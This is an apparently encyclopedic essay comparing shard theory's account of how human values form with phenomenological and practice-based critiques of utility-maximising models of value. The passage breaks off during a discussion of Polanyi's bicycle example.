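# Shard theory and practice-based accounts of human value

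## What are the two accounts of value, and why compare them?

Shard theory is an account of what human values are and how they form. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as part of work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. They describe a person's values as many learned influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts. Practice-based accounts of value are older and come from philosophy. From the 1960s onwards, Hubert Dreyfus, Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre argued in different ways that what people care about shows in their skills, their shared activities and how they understand themselves, and that a list of objectives cannot capture it.

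Both accounts reject the idea that people maximise a utility function. Shard theory draws on neuroscience and machine learning, while the practice-based philosophers draw on descriptions of everyday experience and the history of ethics. Nobody appears to have published a sustained comparison, so it is an open question whether shard theory accepts the philosophers' point, restates it in engineering terms, or misses part of it.

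### Utility functions and inferred preferences

A utility function assigns each outcome a single number, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected number. Suppose a commuter can walk to work or take the bus. Walking always gets her there on time but tired, which is worth 7 to her. The bus gets her there on time and rested eight days out of ten, which is worth 10, and late the other two, which is worth 0. The expected utility of the bus is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she should take it. If being late were worth −10, the expected utility of the bus would be 6, and she should walk. The numbers have to account for everything she cares about, such as sore feet or a colleague left waiting, on one scale.

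The theory does not require the commuter to have numbers in her head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function will represent them. One of the axioms is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists could then infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called "revealed preference".

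Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how machine learning took this over. Since real people are inconsistent, researchers usually assume a noisy version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* grows with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the commuter chooses either option with equal probability. At β = 1, with the bus worth 8 and the walk worth 7, she takes the bus about 73% of the time, and as β grows she takes it nearly always. An observer can use the formula in reverse to estimate her utilities from a record of her choices. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, without limits on the form of the utility function, a person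 who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have a bizarre utility function that rewards exactly that sequence.

Reinforcement learning gave these ideas a practical use. In this kind of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. Somebody has to specify how rewards are assigned, which is easy for a board game, but nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness or honesty. Researchers therefore turned to inferring a reward function from people's behaviour or judgments. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and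 the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Preferences appealed partly because a preference between two answers is a piece of data, whereas "human values" is a vague phrase. They also had a respectable theory behind them. Li (2026) recounts in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that economists had long used preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, assuming that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Economists knew that this proxy could fail, because people may prefer things out of ignorance or because they have adapted to having little. Li also cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference rule out.

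### The preferentist approach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting outlook "preferentist" and break it down into four theses:

- Human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
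- An AI system aligned with several people acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences taken in aggregate.

They present these four theses as a cluster of views and add that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Few researchers would explicitly endorse all four. But anyone who trains a model on pairwise comparisons relies on something close to the descriptive thesis, whatever they believe about human nature.

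Some of their objections are about what the mathematics can express. A standard reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so it cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what happened earlier, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. Completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of two options or finds them equal, also fails in hard cases. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may do neither. A further objection would remain even with better mathematics. A preference is a "thin" concept because it ranks one thing above another without giving reasons, while concepts such as honesty or health are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who knows only a person's rankings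 will have trouble predicting how that person would judge a new case.

### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts that began on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2022, sets out a different view of motivation. The central post, by Pope and Turner, defines human values as "shards", contextually activated influences on decision-making that past rewards have built up. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates this with a friend's smile. The smile sets off a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. The person ends up with a "friendship-shard" that pushes towards spending time together when the friend is near. In this example, the person doesn't need a number that ranks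 friendship against everything else in their life, and doesn't have to want reward. The title of one post in the series, "Reward is not the optimization target", sums up the view that reward shapes a learner without thereby becoming the learner's goal.

### The humanist critique

The philosophical objection relies on two ideas, phenomenology and tacit knowledge. Phenomenology is the study of experience from the first-person point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology*, Edmund Husserl launched it as a movement with a work of 1900–01, and Martin Heidegger later stressed how little of practical life is explicit, as when someone hammers a nail or speaks a native language without attending to the habits that make the action possible. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they can do but cannot fully state, such as how to stay upright on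 a bicycle. Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* appeared in 1966, described it by saying that "we can know more than we can tell".

Tacit knowledge alone does not refute the preferentist approach, because an economist who infers preferences from choices could in principle detect values that the chooser has never put into words. The philosophers needed the stronger claim that what people care about does not have the form of a ranking of outcomes, even an unstated one.

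Dreyfus argued against AI research directly, in a report for the RAND Corporation written in 1964 and then in a 1972 book. He rejected the suggestion that programmers could give a machine human purposes by adding a utility function to its store of facts. On his view, a person's concerns already settle what stands out in a situation before the person starts weighing options. Taylor wrote about human agency. In a 1976 essay, "Responsibility for Self", he introduced the term "strong evaluation" for judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy, and not only as stronger or weaker. Someone who wants revenge and thinks the wish petty is making such a judgment. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, the concept runs through all of his work. MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), wrote about practices, by which he meant complex, socially established cooperative activities with their own standards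 of excellence. Chess is one, and the University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) uses it to explain his distinction between internal and external goods. Tactical awareness and a certain strategic imagination are internal to chess because a person can get them only by playing according to its standards, while money, status and power are external because a player can get them elsewhere.

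"Humanist critique" is a convenient label for the objection the three share, that people are not optimisers of an explicit objective. They do not form a school. Dreyfus drew on Heidegger, while MacIntyre drew on Aristotle and Aquinas and wanted to change modern society as well as its philosophy. MacIntyre's version is the furthest from economics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he rejected the view that moral judgements merely express preferences, and he held that every morality belongs to a particular society.

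All of this predates the list of preferentist theses, so any match between the list and the two accounts is an inference. The accounts overlap most clearly on description. Pope and Turner replace the single function with many context-dependent influences, and the philosophers deny that a function was ever the right sort of description. Both accounts probably also raise a problem for alignment with one person, since "that person's preferences" is not a fixed target if what the person wants varies with the situation.

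The two accounts differ on rationality and on groups. MacIntyre's position conflicts with any view on which reason merely serves whatever preferences a person happens to have. Shard theory's core claim is about how values arise and leaves open what a rational agent ought to do. It also concerns one brain at a time, whereas MacIntyre's internal goods belong to activities that many people keep up together. In Li's example, nurses may learn to prioritize holistic care and patient advocacy, while physicians may learn to prioritize accurate diagnosis and treatment. Pooling individuals' preferences across both groups can blur this difference, which matters in a hospital.

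### A live dispute

Preferentism still appears to be common in AI alignment research. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took four influential papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt with values as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper against a list of questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, as part of the technical method. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

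The sampling probably inflates some of these figures, because papers that cite landmark work on preference-based training are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues themselves find the 87% unsurprising, since reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises a reward by construction. The judgements also vary in reliability. Annotators agreed about 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation and 75% on whether it defined value, but only 53% on whether its conception of values was thin or thick, so the finding that 66% of the papers had a thin conception deserves much less weight. Even so, in a well-cited part of the field, most papers set out to align systems with human values without explaining what values are.

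Smart and colleagues also object to the practice itself. A longer abstract of the paper, which Google Research lists under Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), includes the charge that utility maximisation "abstracts human values away from their lived context". This is close to Dreyfus's position in 1972. Shard theory is interesting here because it came from inside alignment research and also puts context at the centre of value. Its "context" is narrower, though, and consists of the inputs reaching a circuit inside the brain or network.

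### Concession, translation or loss

Shard theory could relate to the humanist critique in three ways, and the relation may differ from one part of the critique to another.

Concession means that shard theory accepts the critics' negative claim, that no single utility function describes what people value. The evidence for it would be statements in which shard theory's proponents reject the same idea the philosophers rejected, for reasons the philosophers would recognise. The proponents need not have drawn on the philosophers' work. According to CHAI's summary, shard theory starts from predictive processing (the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its inputs) and reinforcement learning, and Pope and Turner could have reached the same conclusion without reading any phenomenology. It would count against a concession if the pushes that active shards give for and against plans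 always added up to what a single utility function would recommend, because shard theory would then disagree with preferentism only about mechanism.

Translating a claim of the philosophers means restating it in terms of rewards and circuits without losing its meaning. Similar wording is weak evidence that a translation has succeeded. A good translation must have the same consequences as the original and fail in the same cases, so a counterexample to Dreyfus's claim about how concerns shape what a person notices would also count against its shard-theory counterpart. It would also help if the translation led to experiments that the original did not suggest, such as finding an influence inside a trained network, switching it off, and seeing which behaviour changes.

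Loss means that some part of the critique has no counterpart in shard theory. The best evidence would be a pair of cases that the philosophers can tell apart and a shard theorist cannot. For example, two people might refuse another drink with equal firmness, one because she does not feel like it, the other because he would think less of himself for accepting. For Taylor these are different kinds of motive. There is a loss if a shard theorist can describe them only as pushes of equal strength, but not if shards that respond to a person's own desires can account for the difference. An omission from the 2022 posts would not establish a loss, since Pope and Turner may not have got that far. The critic has to show that the theory could not account for the missing part without assuming the notions it set out to explain, such as worth or a shared standard.

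## How does shard theory say values form and guide choices?

Whether a shard theorist can tell apart two people who refuse a drink depends on what a shard is. Pope and Turner explain this in "The shard theory of human values", the September 2022 post at the centre of their series, by describing how one might form in a baby. They begin with three assumptions about the brain, none of which mentions values:

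- The local wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is largely random at birth. Genes lay out its regions and the broad connections between them, and experience does most of the rest.
- The brain learns by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its mistakes, which machine learning researchers call self-supervised learning. Over time this gives the person a world model, meaning a set of concepts and expectations about how things behave.
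- The brain also learns by reinforcement. Hard-wired circuits release reward after simple events, such as the taste of sugar, and the reward strengthens whatever led to it.

Pope and Turner refer readers to Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, for the assumption about the cortex. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. Pope and Turner regard all three assumptions as fairly mainstream, but much of their account depends on Byrnes's breakdown, which he presents as a hypothesis.

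Pope put the assumption more cautiously when Daniel Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that genes give the cortex some structure, but that this structure holds little information about behaviour. Other circuits, he said, are innate, such as the one that keeps the heart beating and probably the one that pulls a hand away from something painful. He added that infants probably look at face-like shapes more than at other things, a bias that is part of neither prediction nor reward but affects what they later learn about.

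### Why genes cannot specify most values directly

If the cortex learns from scratch, it is hard to see how genes could give a person complex values. In another post in the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner compares this to an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a concept of "tree" during training. They cannot write a program in advance that finds the concept in the network, because they do not know which circuits will encode it. Genes would likewise have to specify any circuits before the brain has learned its concepts. A child's concept of death will probably not form at a predictable place in the cortex, so Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the child afraid. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about family, social status or cheating on a partner.

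Genes can specify circuits connected to the senses, because the nerves from the eye and the tongue are in predictable places. For example, a hard-wired detector for cute faces could trigger reward. On this view, complicated values grow from simple reward circuits.

One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller's 2022 critique of shard theory, pointed out that people have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion synapses. The commenter guessed that describing the reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. These figures make it very unlikely that genes specify each of a person's desires, but they don't rule out a gene-built circuit for a few important ones. Turner originally put the chance that genes can pick out several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%. He raised it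 to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that makes a network store chosen kinds of learning in chosen places.

Genes can also influence learned concepts indirectly. On AXRP, Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats disliked it and ran away. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though all their experience of it had been bad. Pope, following Byrnes, proposes that genes provide a predictor for the taste of salt. As the predictor learns what comes with that taste, it becomes linked to the rat's concept of the sprayer. A hard-wired response to salt deprivation can then make whatever the predictor is linked to attractive. So even in rats, past reward doesn't fully determine what an animal goes after, and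 the three assumptions need some additions.

Pope says he is not defending a blank slate. His starting guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment contribute about half each. Someone born with reward circuits that respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up liking sweets, even without a gene for wanting ice cream. When Filan pressed him on religious behaviour, where the route from genes is less obvious, Pope guessed that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds the feeling of awe. The heritability of complex attitudes remains one of the main objections to the theory.

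### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's central example is a baby who comes to value juice. They offer the details as speculation about how a simple value could form.

A newborn has a few reflexes, such as grasping, and a hard-wired circuit that releases reward when it tastes sugar. Suppose the baby is waving its arms near a juice pouch, happens to grab it, and drinks. The sugar triggers reward, in what Pope and Turner call a reinforcement event. Credit assignment, the process that determines which thoughts or actions the reward strengthens, reinforces the link between seeing the pouch and reaching for it. After some repetition, the baby has a learned reflex to grab a juice pouch when one is in front of it.

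The reflex is useless when the pouch is behind the baby. But the baby has also been learning to predict what it will see, and its world model now includes juice pouches, the fact that they still exist when out of sight, and the effect of turning its head. If the baby turns round and finds the pouch, it gets a drink, and the reward strengthens a further rule to turn round when the pouch is behind it. Pope and Turner call rules like these "subshards". Together they make up the juice-shard, because the same kind of reward formed them all.

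Simple planning can develop in the same way. The baby can already predict what many of its movements will bring into view. If it acts on such a prediction and gets juice, reward strengthens the habit of choosing movements by their expected results. The baby might start with a single movement that it expects to reveal a juice pouch, and later combine several, such as crawling to the kitchen and pulling at a parent's sleeve.

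By this time the baby has other shards as well, and they can conflict. With juice on its left and a friendly adult on its right, a baby that always followed whichever reflex was stronger at the moment might turn back and forth and get neither. This rarely leads to reward, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner describe the settling as a kind of "bidding". When the juice-shard is active, it pushes the baby towards plans that its world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and it may push the baby away from plans that don't. It does this in whatever way has worked before. If recalling the taste of juice has often led the baby to get some, the juice-shard will tend to bring that memory to mind.

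A shard's context is whatever inputs reach its circuit, including thoughts and moods as well as the person's surroundings. Remembering a juice pouch in the fridge can activate the juice-shard even when no pouch is in sight. Pope said on the AXRP podcast that a context can consist entirely of the way someone is thinking. For example, a person might have a shard that activates when their thoughts turn rude and pushes them towards politer ones.

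### Why the baby ends up wanting juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that the baby usually won't end up wanting sugar reward, even though that reward built the juice-shard, because credit assignment works with what the brain was representing at the time. When the baby reached for the pouch, its brain was representing the pouch, its arm and the space between them. The baby had no concept of a reward circuit. Reward therefore strengthens decisions that depend on juice, and the shard comes to steer towards juice.

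In "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner gives an example with an adult. Someone goes for pizza after work and enjoys the first bite. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the outing, such as looking forward to seeing friends or remembering that the restaurant is close. If the person had chosen pizza because they thought it would trigger reward in their brain, that thought would have been strengthened. After enough repetitions, they might care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that many people care about reward this way to some degree, but expects it to motivate them less than the things they learned to want earlier.

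Wanting juice and wanting sugar reward lead to different choices about wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward circuits directly. An adult who loves juice might be offered a wire that would activate the sugar circuit all day. Someone who wanted sugar reward would accept. But the juice lover's world model predicts that they would lie there drinking very little juice, so the juice-shard bids against the wire.

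Turner concludes that an AI system trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, mainly value its reward signal. He also concludes that the reward function shouldn't be read as a utility function, because it is meant to change the system, not to measure how good an outcome is. Pope compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 to minimise its errors in predicting text, but Pope says that if GPT-4 has any goals, minimising those errors is not one of them.

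How far the argument extends depends on the learning algorithm. Turner mainly had in mind policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely a system is to take each action. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the post, records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that predicts the total reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction seems to be a clear case. Turner has also given up a supporting argument, that a learner will not know about reward early enough to start pursuing it. This is true of babies, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. So the overall argument looks stronger as an account of human values than as a forecast about chatbots.

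### How shards influence a choice

Pope told AXRP that values affect both which plans come to mind and which of those plans a person prefers. He asks listeners to imagine working out how to get someone's mother out of a burning building. They will probably think of firefighters carrying her to safety. They probably won't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, so they don't have to reject it, even though it would also get her out. This resembles Dreyfus's claim that a person's concerns settle what stands out before they start weighing options, though Pope reaches his view by thinking about how neural networks generate text.

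Pope and Turner warn that shards are not, in general, full subagents, though talk of bids can make them sound like small people arguing inside the head. Some are little more than reflexes, such as one that is active only when a person is hungry and has a lollipop in the middle of their visual field. Others can draw on the world model and influence long-term plans, and may be active whenever the person thinks about a friend. A shard doesn't need its own beliefs or planner, since all shards can use the same world model and planner.

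They also give no formula for combining bids. Pope declined to tell Filan whether a single shard can both suggest and judge plans or whether different shards do each job, because he saw no evidence for preferring either description. Any numerical example therefore adds an assumption to the theory, and the one below assumes that bids are added together.

### Avoiding the sweets aisle

Some people deliberately avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket so that they won't be tempted. Pope and Turner use this as evidence that people have shards. Suppose a shopper has a health-shard, which is active whenever she plans her shopping, and a sweet-shard, which is much more active when she can see sweets. Their bids on buying a bag of sweets might be:

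| Where the shopper is | Health-shard | Sweet-shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the entrance, out of sight of the sweets | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| In the aisle, looking at the sweets | −3 | +5 | +2 |

Not buying the sweets counts as 0. Suppose also that the aisle is a short cut to the tills and saving time adds 0.5.

At the entrance, the shopper would rather not buy sweets, but she knows from experience that she will buy some if she walks down the aisle. From where she is standing, she values the sweets at −2 and the short cut at 0.5, so walking down the aisle is worth −1.5. Going the long way round is worth 0, so she does that. The health-shard has influenced which context she will be in a minute later, and has kept the sweet-shard from becoming fully active.

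Now suppose she has a fixed utility function, which gives buying sweets the same number wherever she happens to be. If the number is −2, she should take the short cut, leave the sweets on the shelf and end up with 0.5. If it is +2, she should take the short cut, buy the sweets and end up with 2.5. The long way round gives her 0 in both cases. In general, writing *u* for her utility and *s* for the value of the short cut,

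$$\max\{u(\text{buy}),\, u(\text{not buy})\} + s \;>\; u(\text{not buy}) \quad \text{whenever } s > 0$$

She can walk down the aisle without buying anything, so that can't be worse than going round. Pope made the same point on AXRP when Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of sight because they know they would eat them. He said that a person with one fixed utility for Oreos and another for fitness would balance the two and have no reason to hide the packet from themselves.

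An economist could reply that resisting temptation is unpleasant, and that the utility function should include this. If the effort of walking past the sweets without buying any lowers the shopper's utility by 1, the long way round is the best choice again. The example therefore counts against a fixed utility function over sweets, health and time, but not against every possible utility function. Shard theory does at least offer an account of where the temptation comes from and when it should be strongest. It also suggests that avoidance will have a lasting effect. A shopper who rarely sees sweets will rarely eat them, so reward will rarely strengthen the sweet-shard, and shards that can plan ahead may gradually gain influence over those that can't.

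### $500 today or $505 tomorrow

In Pope and Turner's other example, people tend to take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but they tend to wait the extra day when the choice is between $500 in 365 days and $505 in 366 days.

A standard way to represent impatience in a utility function is to multiply the value of money by a discount factor δ for every day of delay, so that *x* dollars in *t* days are worth δ<sup>*t*</sup>*x* today. Taking the $500 today means that

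$$500 > 505\,\delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta < \frac{500}{505} \approx 0.990$$

Choosing to wait the extra day a year from now means that

$$505\,\delta^{366} > 500\,\delta^{365}, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta > \frac{500}{505}$$

The 365-day delay cancels out, so δ would have to be both below and above 500/505. The contradiction remains even if the person values the extra $5 less than the first $5, because the utilities of $500 and $505 can replace the amounts. Taking today's $500 would also imply extreme impatience in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.990 a day, $1,000 in a year would be worth about $26 now.

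According to Pope and Turner, the two questions activate different shards. People have often been rewarded quickly for taking something immediately available, which has strengthened their tendency to do so. Only the offer of money today resembles those occasions. For illustration, a shard for having more money might bid 1 for the $505 in both cases, while a shard for getting money now bids 3 for the $500 today and 0 for the $500 in a year. The person then chooses the $500 in the first case and the $505 in the second. They may change their mind if someone repeats the offer on day 365, when the $500 is available immediately.

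This example is weaker evidence for shards than the sweets aisle, because a small change to the discounting formula also produces both answers. The changed formula, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, values *x* dollars in *t* days at *x*/(1 + *kt*). With *k* = 0.02, tomorrow's $505 is worth about $495 now, so the person takes today's $500. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth about $60.20 and $60.70 now, so the person waits for the larger one. Shard theory offers an explanation of why discounting might have this shape, based on what a person's past rewards have strengthened, but it does not predict the value of *k*.

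### Why people cannot list their values

Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain why nobody seems able to write down everything they value. When people try, they think of some situations and state a principle that fits them. The principle reflects the shards active at the time. A different situation activates other shards, and the principle then seems to imply something absurd.

Pope and Turner use the principle that people should maximise joy as an example. It may sound right to someone thinking about suffering and happiness. But if they then imagine a world in which everyone is permanently blissful and nobody does anything, shards concerned with achievement, friendship or emotions other than joy may bid against the principle. Moral philosophers look for such cases when they test a theory with counterexamples. Pope and Turner point out that people cannot consult all their shards at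 once, and have no list of all the contexts that might activate one.

On AXRP, Pope added that he no longer thinks shards might make every trade that benefits them all until the person behaves like a maximiser of expected utility, because this would take far too much computation. To give each shard its proper weight, a person would need to predict which contexts they will be in and how every shard would respond there, and the number of possible inputs is probably exponentially large. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could complete the list, but it is different from the philosophers' claim that values do not have the form of a list.

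The account also relies on defining "value" broadly, as any contextual influence on decisions. A parent's love for a child counts, and so might a tendency to sit at the same café table, which most people would call a habit. Filan raised this problem in the interview, pointing out that people often think of an action only because it is easy or they have done it before.

Pope answers that people endorse some of these influences more than others, partly because other people give them feedback about which preferences to have and partly because they have learned preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may want to remain a good person but not mind a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python. It remains an open question whether this captures what it means to judge a desire unworthy.

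Pope said that abstract reflection very rarely determines what people want to eat. Filan offered himself as a difficult case, since he is a vegan who likes the taste of meat. Pope called this unusual and suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend moral principles from people to animals. That may be right, but Pope offered this explanation after hearing about the behaviour. Without an independent way of identifying shards, a shard theorist can propose one for almost anything a person does.

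### What the 2022 post leaves out

Pope and Turner acknowledge that their post doesn't cover several ways people acquire values, including moral philosophy done without external reward. In the juice example, a taste of sugar accompanies each step of learning. But someone can lie awake thinking about how they treated a friend, conclude that they were wrong, and behave differently afterwards, even though nothing happened that a hard-wired circuit would detect.

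Pope gave a partial answer in the AXRP interview. Things that reliably come before a reward can become rewarding themselves. A dog that always hears a certain sound before getting a treat will eventually find the sound rewarding. Pope said that people similarly learn to assess their own thoughts, and that these assessments can strengthen or weaken a line of thinking without any outside event. Byrnes calls this "RL on thoughts", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Pope compared it to steering a language model with a classifier, a small program that labels text as positive or negative. Researchers can use the classifier's output to adjust the model's internal state so that it writes more cheerfully. The classifier he had in mind was trained on only 200 positive and negative examples, and text written to get the highest possible score from it would probably be nonsense. If people's assessments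 of their own thoughts are equally rough, those assessments can guide reflection but would be a poor final standard for it.

The post also leaves out imitation and cultural osmosis, the absorption of values from the surrounding society. Both are hard to fit to the juice example. A child may copy the way her grandmother greets strangers before anyone has rewarded her for it, and someone who grows up in a devout village may find certain jokes shocking without being able to name an occasion when they learned this. Predictive learning could explain part of this, because a child who can predict what her grandmother will do knows what to copy. But she would still need a reason to copy it, and to copy her grandmother rather than the stranger. Pope's remark that people give each other feedback on their preferences covers praise and disapproval, but such feedback depends on a community that already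 has views about which preferences are good.

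## Why do phenomenologists say that human values cannot be written down as an objective?

Phenomenologists think that a list of someone's values would be the wrong kind of thing to capture those values, even if the person had time to check every context and finish it. This view comes mainly from Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger's description of everyday life. Polanyi, Ludwig Wittgenstein and John McDowell were not phenomenologists, but their arguments about skill, rules and moral judgement support a similar conclusion.

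### Hammers, picture frames and horse races

Heidegger's example of hammering comes from *Being and Time* (1927). A person barely notices the hammer while the work goes well. If the hammer is awkward to use, she may notice that it is too heavy for this job. She is likely to think of it as an object with a certain weight only if she stops working. Heidegger thought that philosophers had started from this detached attitude and then tried to explain practical life by adding purposes to it. He also pointed out that a piece of equipment makes sense only as part of a larger arrangement. A car's turn signal, for example, means nothing without traffic rules, other drivers and places to go.

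In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) takes Heidegger to mean that people absorbed in a task don't apply concepts to the things they are using. Dreyfus calls this skilled, unreflective activity "coping". Londen, in a survey of the research programme that Dreyfus started, gives the example of a person who walks into a room where a picture is hanging crooked. The usual philosophical explanation is that she straightens it because she believes it is crooked and wants it to be straight. On Dreyfus's view, the picture strikes her as needing adjustment and she reaches out, without having to represent the outcome she is bringing about.

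Coping relies on a background of skills and shared understanding that lets people make sense of a situation before they reason about it. In Londen's example, a supermarket shopper treats the items on the shelves as food and the person at the checkout as a human being, though she has probably never thought about either.

The background might still be a large set of beliefs that people don't bother to state. Londen points out that, according to some philosophers, people can have beliefs based on good reasons they cannot put into words, and that the content of a belief can be arbitrarily fine-grained. So the difficulty of describing the background does not show that it is something other than belief.

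Dreyfus's better argument concerns relevance. In his 1972 book, a man betting on a horse race would normally consider the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey. But if the jockey's mother died yesterday, that could matter too. Charles Taylor, who worked out the example in a letter to Dreyfus, observed that nobody would have filed the effects of grief under "horse racing", since grief is relevant to countless other things. A program that stored facts separately would have to check them all, which would take too long, or exclude some in advance and perhaps miss the one that mattered. The man sees racing as a dangerous effort in which many things can go wrong, so the mother's obituary catches his attention. If this understanding consisted of more stored beliefs, he would need some way to find the relevant ones, and the same problem would arise.

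This was a strong argument against the AI programs of the time. It did not show that machines could never pick out what is relevant, and Dreyfus was wrong to predict in the same book that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely. A current language model could probably identify why the obituary is relevant. But his claim about people doesn't depend on that prediction. He argued that wanting to pick a winner already involves seeing the race in a certain way, and is not an extra item that the man adds to a neutral set of facts.

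Scholars disagree about how much of this is Heidegger's own view. Londen reports that some of them call the blend of Dreyfus and Heidegger "Dreydegger", either affectionately or dismissively. Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger’s Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, argues that Dreyfus neglects Heidegger's interest in how people understand their own existence and reduces understanding to skill in reaching goals, which successful AI might turn out to have.

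### Discovering what one needs

In his chapter on human needs, Dreyfus explains why he rejects the idea of helping a machine by adding a utility function to its facts. The idea seems obvious if people's goals determine what is relevant to them.

Dreyfus starts from a remark by Satosi Watanabe, a researcher in pattern recognition, that people have values while machines have objectives. Watanabe thought that values were less specific than objectives and partly emotional. Dreyfus replies that this can't be the whole difference, because a programmer could represent a vague objective as a range on a numerical scale. He thinks Watanabe's mistake was to treat a value as one more property of an object, like its colour. A person's concerns organise the whole situation throughout an activity, whereas a program has to check its progress against a table of objectives at set intervals. The programmer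 must also make that table specific in advance. Parents who want a children's party to go well have no rule about how many minutes a shy guest may sit alone, but they can see when it has been too long.

Dreyfus accepts that many human goals are explicit, but he argues that people often find out what they need only by coming across something that satisfies them. He takes this idea from Samuel Todes, whose 1963 doctoral dissertation was about the role of the body in experience. According to Todes, a need first appears as restlessness or discomfort. The person tries various things without a definite criterion for judging them, until one brings what Todes calls gratification. It then seems to her that she needed this all along, and she overlooks how indefinite the need was before. Todes calls the first satisfaction of a need a "creative discovery".

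Dreyfus gives the example of a man who falls in love. He did not need this particular woman before he met her, but now he does, and he looks back on his earlier life as one in which she was missing. Dreyfus thinks the man has learned something about himself and has also become someone with a new need. By contrast, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had said that a problem-solving program must at least have a way to recognise a satisfactory solution. Somebody has to supply that criterion before the program starts.

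Dreyfus's argument works well against an objective that someone has to state in advance, but it is much weaker against the claim that some function fits a person's choices after the fact. An economist might say that the man had a utility function for partners all along and has now found someone who scores highly on it. Suppose that Anna and Maria would have suited him equally well, so that each was worth 10, and he happened to meet Anna. If the numbers haven't changed, he should be willing to exchange Anna for Maria, and he isn't. The economist can always fix this kind of mismatch by making the numbers depend on the man's history, so that once he has fallen in love with Anna, she is worth 10 and Maria is worth 2. But the new function amounts to a record of what he would come to need in each life he might lead, and he could not have written it down beforehand.

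Dreyfus goes further and concludes that a digital machine could not have needs like these, because it is always in a definite state. This doesn't follow, because a newborn's brain is presumably in a definite physical state too, and that does not settle whom the child will love in thirty years.

### Knowing how to ride a bicycle

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, reached his view of tacit knowledge by thinking about skills. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he discussed how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. At speed *v* and an angle of lean θ, the turn that balances the lean has the radius

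$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 5°, a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second needs a turn with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is about 7 metres, so the turn has to be four times as sharp. Very few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not help a beginner much, because nobody can measure the angle and calculate the radius before falling off.

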